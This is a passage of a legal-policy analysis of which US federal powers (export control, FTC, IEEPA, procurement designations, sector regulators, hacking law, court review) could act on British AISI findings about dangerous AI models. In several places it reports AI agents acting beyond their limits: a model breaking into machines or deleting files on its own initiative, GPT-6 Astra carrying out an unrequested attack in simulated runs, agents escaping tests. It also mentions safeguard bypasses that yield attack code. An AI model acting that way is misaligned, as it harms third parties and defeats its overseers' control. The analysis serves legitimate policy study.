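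The article supports the argument with an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute and an expert in arms-export rules asked models from four leading American developers for information about several categories of weapons. Every model answered plain questions, with no attempt to get around safeguards, by producing something that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers applied the State Department's separate rules on weapons, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate. Still, the experiment makes it hard to claim that a model's output could never be controlled technology.

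This argument justifies controlling particular answers, but Lutnick's order covered everything the models did. A Canadian who used Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet wasn't receiving information about cyber weapons. The government has a strong case for controlling weights and a plausible argument for controlling dangerous outputs, but neither fully supports the order it issued.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

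An export normally means sending something out of the country. The EAR also count it as an export when someone in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, and they treat that person's home country as the destination. This is called a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian engineer, it may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to Brazil.

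Lutnick's letter applied both ideas to people who use a model through an API. One argument for this is that an adversary may care much more about what a model can do than about having a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the technology stays in the United States while access to its capability crosses the border. A foreign intelligence service that could use Mythos 5 to break into networks would gain a lot without obtaining the weights.

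However, BIS had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says that companies widely rely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website after the June order.

A 2016 BIS rule also works against the government. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said then that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets text back, without seeing the weights, design or source code. The essay calls treating that as a release of the model "a considerable stretch".

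Members of Congress also seem to have doubted that the existing law reached this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreign remote access to controlled items. The bill hadn't become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Its critics' inference is that nobody would legislate for a power that BIS already had. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt, and courts are wary of reading much into a bill that only one chamber has passed. The bureau's own opinions are better evidence. It can change its mind, but an agency would normally have to admit the change and explain it, and Lutnick's letter did neither. (ECRA exempts export decisions from much of the ordinary court review that enforces this.)

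Commerce could respond that heavy use of a model does reveal the technology. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model many of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the models' answers reveal nothing about the technology behind them.

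The Harvard Law Review essay answers this well by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Software exists as source code, which programmers write and read, and as object code, which computers run. A skilled person can sometimes slowly reconstruct an imperfect version of the source code from the object code. The EAR still leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the risk of distillation shouldn't make every conversation with a model a release. Distillation also requires many questions, so it would more easily justify limits on suspicious accounts than a ban on every foreign user.

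The argument from outputs avoids the difficulty because a model clearly releases its answer to the person who asked. If the answer contains controlled technology, the developer has probably exported it. Just Security adds that civil penalties under the export rules don't depend on fault, so a developer may be liable even when a user has tricked the model. But on 12 June Commerce banned answers that no one had yet requested. The Harvard essay compares those answers to the potential access that BIS had said was not a release.

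Under the rules in force in June, the critics had the better argument about ordinary API access. The government would have a much stronger case if it limited its claim to attack code that a model had given to foreign users. AISI's deployed-model finding could help show that this had happened. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for acting, though someone would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

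### Could Commerce act by letter under section 4817?

ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817, requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1), which Lutnick cited, allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. The use of a letter is therefore the least controversial part of the order.

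Before the letter can be sent, the section requires the government to have identified the technology through a process that involves several departments and a period for public comment. Kessler said that the June order had no interagency review and didn't need one. The four House members had asked on what basis Commerce claimed it could skip the process.

Section 4817 requires a technology to be identified before it is controlled, even on an interim basis, so Commerce wouldn't have a very persuasive case for an interim control without that step. It could say that such a control would be pointless if it had to wait for a process that takes months or years. It could add that BIS asked the public about AI in November 2018, when it listed machine learning among the fields that might contain emerging technologies, but that request covered a whole field and did not identify a kind of model that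 needs a licence.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to act quickly, using 0Y521, the control list's holding category for items that BIS wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent entry. BIS could publish technical criteria there, so every developer would know whether its models met them. This would be a slower response than a letter to a British finding about one model, but it would also cover rival models with the same problem.

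### Could a rule on military intelligence justify a worldwide ban?

Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence service of a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Unlike section 4817, it requires no earlier process to identify the technology.

There is a fair case that Mythos 5 posed this risk. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, an ability that would interest any intelligence service. Mayer Brown, which is sceptical of much else in the order, accepts that public information gave BIS a factual basis for the concern.

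Lutnick, however, imposed the requirement on every country. On its face, the order stopped even a hospital in Denmark from using Fable 5 because of what a Chinese intelligence officer might do with it. The firm says the rule had never before been used against all foreign persons everywhere, regardless of their purpose. Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk at all, and the House members asked for one.

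A ban limited to China and Russia might achieve little if Anthropic's safeguards don't work and the company can't tell its users apart. Online customers can lie about where they are. A Chinese officer, for example, could open an account through a front company in Denmark, and neither Anthropic nor BIS would necessarily know. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban on preventive grounds, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards weren't good enough.

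This works reasonably well for anonymous users, but much less well for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose names and nationalities the company knows. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those employees and the listed partners' foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. That suggests the original order was broader than the risk required.

A British finding would have to fit this rule's purpose. A finding that a model helps users break into networks fits, especially if AISI has evidence that state hackers are trying the bypass. It would be much harder to connect the rule with a model that deletes files on its own initiative.

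### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the order. The only known legal challenge came from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that used Fable 5 to build drafting software for lawyers. Its developers in Canada lost access on 12 June, as did everyone else. On 23 June the company sued the government in the federal district court in Washington and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a firm that falls behind in AI can't catch up later.

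Legion argued that no statute authorised the order, and that using a hosted model is not an export under ECRA or the EAR. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to a Supreme Court decision in February 2026 against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also raised free-speech points in its complaint.

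The court never ruled on these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls. The government therefore faces no adverse ruling if it sends a similar letter to another developer, though it has no favourable ruling to cite. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. A short order is also difficult to test in court. This one lasted 18 days, and even a preliminary ruling usually takes longer.

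### How far an export order reaches

Export law governs what foreign persons receive. It gives BIS no power over an American citizen who uses an American model in the United States, or over a company whose American staff use one internally. American customers lost access to the models under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in time.

Another developer might prepare for an identical letter by checking its customers' identities in advance. It could then cut off foreigners and continue selling at home. It would lose a lot of money, which might lead it to fix the problem, but the order wouldn't protect an American hospital from an American criminal using the same model.

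In the deployed-model case, BIS could repeat its June order, probably within a day of receiving AISI's report. The finding concerns cyberattacks through an API, so it resembles the facts Commerce acted on before. A new order would have the same legal weaknesses, particularly on whether API access is an export. A more careful letter might restrict only accounts whose users the company hasn't verified, or name the attack code that concerns BIS, and end once independent testers had confirmed a fix. BIS showed on 26 June that it can exempt named groups.

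Any such letter would need to exempt AISI too. AISI is part of the British government and therefore a foreign person, so an order worded like Lutnick's would bar the developer from giving it the model, even though AISI had found the problem. AISI couldn't lawfully check whether the fix worked until the developer had a licence. The exemption of 26 June doesn't seem to have covered AISI, since Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations. A British official might reasonably hesitate to send Washington a finding if the first effect could be that AISI loses access to the model.

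An export order would do less about the unreleased-model finding, because the danger comes from how the model itself behaves during routine work, and the model would behave the same way for an American engineer. BIS could require a licence before the company moved the weights to a data centre abroad or let foreign employees work with them directly. Its legal position would be stronger than for API access, because those employees handle the technology itself.

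The effect could still be large, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might shut out some of the people needed to repair the model. A company could reduce the disruption with a technology control plan, which involves logging who uses the model, screening staff and securing the systems. Just Security describes such plans as a standard tool in universities and the defence industry. A plan would improve the company's security and might help investigators later, but Americans could still use the model, and it could keep breaking into machines.

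An order could do the most good in the open-weights case, because the weights haven't left the company yet. Putting them on a public website sends them to anyone in the world, which is much closer to an ordinary export than answering questions through an API. BIS could also cite section 744.4 of the EAR, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, applies to every destination and allows BIS to impose a licence requirement by letter. That rule would fit AISI's finding better than the military-intelligence rule did in June.

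The company's strongest defence would be the exclusion for published material. Under section 734.7, the EAR generally do not cover technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. After release, the weights would almost certainly qualify, and the developer would have lost control of them anyway, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Even the Diffusion Rule's entry for weights excluded open models, according to Reddie.

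The law is less clear during the week before release. The weights are still private, so BIS could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply yet and that uploading them without a licence would be an illegal export. The company would answer that the exclusion protects publishing, and that it makes no sense to need permission for an act that takes the material outside the rules. It would also raise the First Amendment. BIS has the better argument on timing, but the company's reading is closer to the exclusion's purpose, which is to exempt open publication from export law.

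BIS could change the exclusion, as it did for guns, instead of relying on a letter alone. In a 2020 rule, it kept control of certain files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make a firearm, even when someone posts them publicly online. A similar exception for weights that give serious help with biological weapons would fill the gap, at least on paper. BIS often issues rules that take effect the day it publishes them, so a week could be long enough if it had a text ready when AISI's report arrived.

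## Other federal powers that could be used against a dangerous model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act directly on behalf of a dangerous model's American customers, whom export control does little to help. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and covers most businesses, except banks and a few other industries. The FTC does not need a foreign buyer, a military use or a new regulation to open a case against a developer.

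### When a safety claim becomes deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, which for safety claims usually means competent testing.

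This is why a finding from AISI changes a developer's legal position. Suppose the developer in the deployed-model case tells customers that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Before AISI's report arrives, the company can point to its own tests. Afterwards it knows of evidence that customers can get working attack code, so repeating the claim is risky unless it has fixed the bypass or has good evidence that AISI is wrong. An honest disagreement between two sets of testers isn't deception, but if the company ignores the report and leaves its safety page unchanged, the FTC can show that it knew of the evidence and when it found out.

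The deception power works poorly against a company that says little. A court may treat "we take safety seriously" as a boast that nobody relies on, whereas anyone can check a claim that a filter blocks 99% of attacks. Developers that publish detailed safety reports therefore face more legal risk than those that publish nothing, which discourages disclosure. Officials can also stretch the power to serve political ends. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice.

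Against a silent company, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is an encouraging precedent. Neovi ran a website where people could create cheques, but it didn't properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and a federal appeals court held Neovi responsible even though its users had created the cheques. A developer that keeps selling access after learning of a serious bypass is in a somewhat similar position, particularly once there are real victims.

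The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a narrower view. In 2024 the commission accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Ferguson dissented because he didn't think the possibility of misuse made a general tool illegal. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, after he became chairman. AISI's deployed-model finding, which shows only that customers could get attack code, is closer to *Rytr* than to *Neovi*. The FTC would have a better case if AISI could also point to actual attacks.

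### What the FTC can order

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony through a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. The recipient has up to 20 days to ask the commission to withdraw or narrow it. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. A judge can grant a temporary order within days. The commission would need evidence ready by then, so AISI's test transcripts could let it bring a case much sooner.

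The order must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. A judge would probably object to an order to "make the model safe" for the same reason. An order to switch off a named feature, or to verify the identity of customers who ask for security work, would have a better chance of being upheld. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so the injunction matters more than any financial penalty.

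### The 2026 investigation

The FTC is already investigating AI developers. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), a senior official told Reuters that the inquiry was industry-wide and included Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. Infobae also reports that Reuters called the inquiry the first official US enforcement action over rogue agents.

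On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reported that by early November it had announced no legal action against either company. The inquiry had then been running for several months, which suggests roughly how long the FTC takes when it isn't seeking an emergency injunction.

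These demands would fit a deception case. If a company advertised its models as controllable without disclosing that agents had escaped their tests, the FTC would want to compare the incident records with the marketing. An unfairness case would be harder. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the inquiry also concerns whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including during testing. The FTC has won similar arguments about data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court accepted that a hotel chain's careless protection of guests' data could be unfair. But Wyndham's guests were its customers, whereas a runaway agent could damage the computer of someone who had never dealt with the developer.

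The investigation puts pressure on a developer even without a lawsuit. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and it warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC could also make sure that it learns of future British findings. Ferguson co-chairs a presidential task force that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to an Axios report relayed by Infobae. A task force can't create a legal duty by itself, but the FTC can under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to file special reports. It used that power in its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). If a new 6(b) order covered tests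 by outside bodies, a developer would have to hand over AISI's report even if it disputed the findings. AISI could also send the report itself, under the confidentiality protections of the SAFE WEB Act.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the statute behind most American sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can do this within a day and without public comment. People who wilfully break the rules face up to 20 years in prison.

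The government may be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against an American company. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, because foreigners could benefit from its property. A government lawyer could argue that foreign hackers are the threat and that foreign customers' accounts supply the foreign interest in property that the law requires. That might justify cutting off those accounts. It would hardly justify cutting off a customer in Ohio, because the model comes from an American company and an American criminal could misuse it just as easily. Courts may also be more cautious about new uses of IEEPA now that the Supreme Court has held, in February 2026, that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

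The Harvard Law Review essay on the June export order considered IEEPA as a substitute and judged it a less secure legal basis than export control. IEEPA does cover services more readily, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, and IEEPA contains an exception that export law lacks.

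Congress added the exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It stops the President from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds, whatever their format and whether or not they are sold. It is meant to let Americans exchange ideas with people in sanctioned countries. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because TikTok users were sharing informational materials.

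A model's answers are mostly text, so they look like informational materials too, and Legion LegalTech made that argument in its lawsuit over the June order. The government could reply that Treasury rules protect only material that already exists, whereas a model writes each answer on request. That reply wouldn't work for published weights, which exist before anyone downloads them. The government would have to argue that weights are a tool rather than information, or that they are among the materials the exception leaves out because export law controls them for security reasons.

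President Trump used IEEPA in 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873 on the technology supply chain. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals in information and communications technology that a company under a foreign adversary's control designed, made or supplied, if the deal poses an undue risk. In 2024 Commerce used it to ban the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The order does not cover an American developer's model, however dangerous, because no adversary supplied it. It would be much better suited to acting on a British finding about Kimi K3, the Chinese model that AISI and CAISI assessed together.

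After a finding about an American model, the President could more sensibly use IEEPA against the attackers. Under Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, the Treasury can block the property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad, and American companies must then stop serving them. But officials must first identify the attackers, and a sanctioned hacker can open an account under another name.

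### Purchasing and the designation of Anthropic

The government can stop buying a model. Two statutes also let officials exclude its developer as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026, after the two disagreed over limits on Claude's use.

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, decide in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

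Officials can use these powers quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, three days after giving Anthropic his ultimatum, and signed the formal papers on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three challenged actions. In it, they warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, change or shut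 down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company. Lin held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misread a statute about adversaries. Section 3252 does not authorise Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the armed forces, and Lin was particularly critical of that order.

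On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any hostile motive. By his reasoning, Anthropic did so when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not the company's advocacy, the opposite of what Lin had found.

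Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress wasn't thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that, under the majority's reading, officials might designate a software firm because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Henderson's reading of "manipulate" is more convincing. Katsas has a textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the 2010 law has "adversary", but that phrase determines who can create the risk, not what counts as manipulation.

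In June, Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk "legally dubious". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the government can rely on the designation it won. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk.

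None of this took Claude off the market. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The surviving ban applies to what contractors use "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and ordinary customers can still buy the model. It isn't clear whether the ban covers a contractor's payroll software or other office tools, so National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

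A British finding would give the Pentagon technical evidence about the model, which it lacked in California. If AISI showed that outsiders could bypass a model's safeguards, officials could argue under section 4713 that "any person" might manipulate the model. But the developer might respond by training the model to refuse more requests, and under the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning, that training is also a form of manipulation that can justify an exclusion.

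A simpler tool for civilian agencies is the binding operational directive, which CISA prepares to tell them how to protect their computers. The Department of Homeland Security used one in 2017 to make agencies start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. In June 2026 the White House told CISA, in Executive Order 14409, to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems. A directive about a model that AISI had found dangerous would protect government networks without calling the developer a national security threat.

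### Regulators of products that contain a model

Some agencies regulate a product or a business that uses the model. They often have more power than the FTC, but only over that use.

When the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device, including diagnostic software, would cause death or serious harm, it must order the responsible company to stop distributing it immediately. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and a recall may follow. This power depends on what the seller intends the product to do, so the FDA could stop a diagnostic tool built on AISI's deployed model while the same model kept answering questions through the API. Congress has also excluded some software that only advises doctors, if the doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves.

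The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety defect, including a software defect. It usually investigates first, then persuades the company to recall the cars voluntarily. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change its Autopilot driver-assistance software, more than two years after NHTSA opened an investigation. If a carmaker had built a model into its driving system, AISI's evidence of a bypass could be a good reason to start an investigation. NHTSA would still have to show that the bypass created a risk on the road.

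Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank hires an outside company to perform certain services, bank regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it. They can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and if the practice threatens the bank's condition or its depositors, they can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. A regulator with AISI's report could therefore order a bank to disconnect a model from its payment systems that day. Some banks have acted without an order. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* cites a Reuters report that large American banks were limiting outside AI agents' access to customer accounts.

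These regulators know their industries, and their orders affect few users outside them. They may be the best place to send a finding about a particular use. But AISI's three findings concern general abilities and behaviour, and no sector regulator is responsible for a model that writes attack code for anyone who asks.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law against hacking. Its offences include intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information or causing damage. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing this law against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who "employ" AI agents to do it. A customer who gets attack code from AISI's deployed model and uses it on a company's network could be prosecuted under this law like any other hacker.

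A developer probably isn't criminally liable when hackers misuse its model. Prosecutors can charge someone who helps a criminal, but they must prove that the helper meant the crime to succeed. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding traffickers by supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law. The Supreme Court held that selling a lawful product while knowing that some buyers will misuse it does not amount to aiding their crimes. A developer that ignored AISI's warning would look worse than one that never received it, but it still wouldn't be trying to help hackers.

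The statute is even harder to apply to a model that acts on its own initiative. Prosecutors can't charge a model, because it isn't a person. The statute punishes reckless damage in some cases, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. In the unreleased-model case, nobody intended that access, and the person running the model might have been a British tester rather than the developer's employee.

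AISI's finding would matter more if the company read the report and then gave the same model the same internet access again. A prosecutor could then argue that the company knew what would happen, and courts sometimes treat near certainty as intent. But the evidence would have to be strong, and even GPT-6 Astra completed its unrequested attack in fewer than a third of AISI's simulated runs, which is alarming but well short of near certainty.

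Ferguson has a different view of the real incidents. Infobae reported that he told Reuters in September that the systems had carried out instructions they received, based on reviews of the logs. He has also suggested that developers should be liable when their instructions lead to a hack. Where he is right about the facts, intent is much less of a problem because a person told the agent to attack. But an instruction to win a hacking exercise isn't quite an instruction to break into a stranger's server, and a prosecutor would have to overcome that difference. No federal prosecution of an AI developer has yet tested the point.

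The owner of the damaged machine can sue under the same statute for compensation and an injunction if the losses are large enough. But the Act expressly rules out claims for the "negligent design" of software, so a victim could sue someone who broke its rules on access but couldn't use the Act to sue a developer for building its model carelessly. Prosecutors can punish an intrusion months or years later, but they have no general power to order a model off the market.

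### Applying these powers to the three findings

The FTC is the best fit for the finding about the deployed model. It could send the developer a demand within days and compare AISI's report with what the company tells its customers. If the report contradicted a specific claim the company had made, the FTC could ask a judge to stop the claim or require a narrow fix. CISA and the bank regulators could protect their own sectors in the meantime. If the company had promised nothing and nobody had yet used the bypass in an attack, the FTC would need to apply the unfairness test more broadly than its chairman seems inclined to.

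These powers add little in the open-weights case. Section 13(b) allows an injunction against a company that is "about to" break the law, so the FTC could go to court before the publication date. But it would have to persuade a judge that giving away a model is an unfair practice because a stranger might later use it to make a biological weapon, and no court has accepted anything like that. Under 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), it is a crime to distribute information on how to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A company that publishes weights for researchers has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Export control gives officials a stronger argument, despite its difficulties with published material.

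None of these powers fits the unreleased-model finding well. The company hasn't sold the model or made claims about it to customers, and the danger has no foreign source. No federal agency is buying the model, and no regulated product contains it. The FTC might still demand the company's records, since its 2026 inquiry already covers incidents during testing, and a 6(b) order could require regular reports. The government could learn a great deal about the model this way. But to make the company stop running it, officials would have to persuade a court that a company's use of its own model on its own computers can be an unfair practice.

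## What courts and the Constitution allow

If a US agency orders a developer to withdraw a model because of a British finding, the developer can ask a federal court to cancel the order, and so can a customer that loses access. The court will decide whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and respected the company's constitutional rights. It won't run its own tests to see whether the model is dangerous. How closely the court reviews the order depends on which statute the agency used. Export control, the fastest power, gets the lightest review.

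### Ordinary review of an agency's order

People can challenge most federal orders under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). A court can set aside an order that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, was issued without a required procedure, violates the Constitution, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the agency has no sensible explanation for it. The judge relies on the administrative record, which is the material the agency considered. If officials acted on a phone call from London and put nothing in the record, they would probably lose. But the court might only send the decision back for a better explanation, and the agency could reissue the order if it had AISI's transcripts by then.

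A company whose model is offline can't wait a year for a final ruling, so it would ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend the order while the case continues. It must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one. AISI's finding could matter a lot at this stage, because a judge who doubts the agency's legal power may still hesitate to let a dangerous model back on sale.

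The government can also lift an order before a judge rules. It did so in June, and the only customer that had sued dropped its case. Another customer might continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government can't end a lawsuit by reversing its action unless it shows that it won't do the same thing again.

### Why export orders are harder to challenge

Congress exempted export control from most of this review. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. One of its two exceptions entitles a company to a hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty. A developer therefore can't bring an ordinary claim that Commerce misread AISI's evidence or gave poor reasons, but it can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires* (beyond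 its powers).

An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected that Commerce was penalising it for unknowingly helping with illegal exports. FedEx argued that Congress had removed only APA review, so the judges should simply ask whether Commerce had exceeded its statute. The court refused. It held that a challenger must show more than an ordinary mistake of law or fact, and must prove that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

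The judges compared an *ultra vires* claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025 in *NRC v. Texas*, a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste. It complained that litigants often present routine arguments about an agency's authority as *ultra vires* claims.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how much discretion the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department. The department had restricted exports to a Chinese spinning mill because of alleged forced labour. The mill pointed out that the relevant part of ECRA refers to a policy on weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. The court ruled against the mill, partly because ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits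 it.

That ruling weakens the case against an order like the one in June. Many of the best arguments against the June order come from the bureau's own rules and advice, such as its 2016 statement that potential access to technology isn't a release. But in *Changji* the court doubted that breaking an agency's own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. It also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the provision, so critics of the order would gain little by citing the Remote Access Security Act. A court could agree that API access probably isn't an export and still leave the order in force.

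The challenger's best statutory argument may be that Commerce skipped the public process in section 4817, a fairly specific requirement. But a court could still uphold the order under the military-intelligence rule, which requires no such process.

The *FedEx* opinion gives challengers some help. It describes an earlier case as holding that, even in *ultra vires* suits, an agency must defend its action with the reasons it gave when it acted. Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the restrictions.

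A developer might get a fuller ruling by defying the order and defending itself in a criminal case, because the court would have to decide whether the company had exported anything. But a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would try this.

### How courts read the statute

Courts examine an agency's legal powers more closely when the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies. For 40 years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they still respect discretion that Congress has given an agency.

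*Loper Bright* didn't change how courts review facts. If the FTC relied on AISI's report about the deployed model, a judge would probably defer to the FTC's technical judgement that the bypass works, but would decide independently whether selling the model in that condition could be an "unfair" practice.

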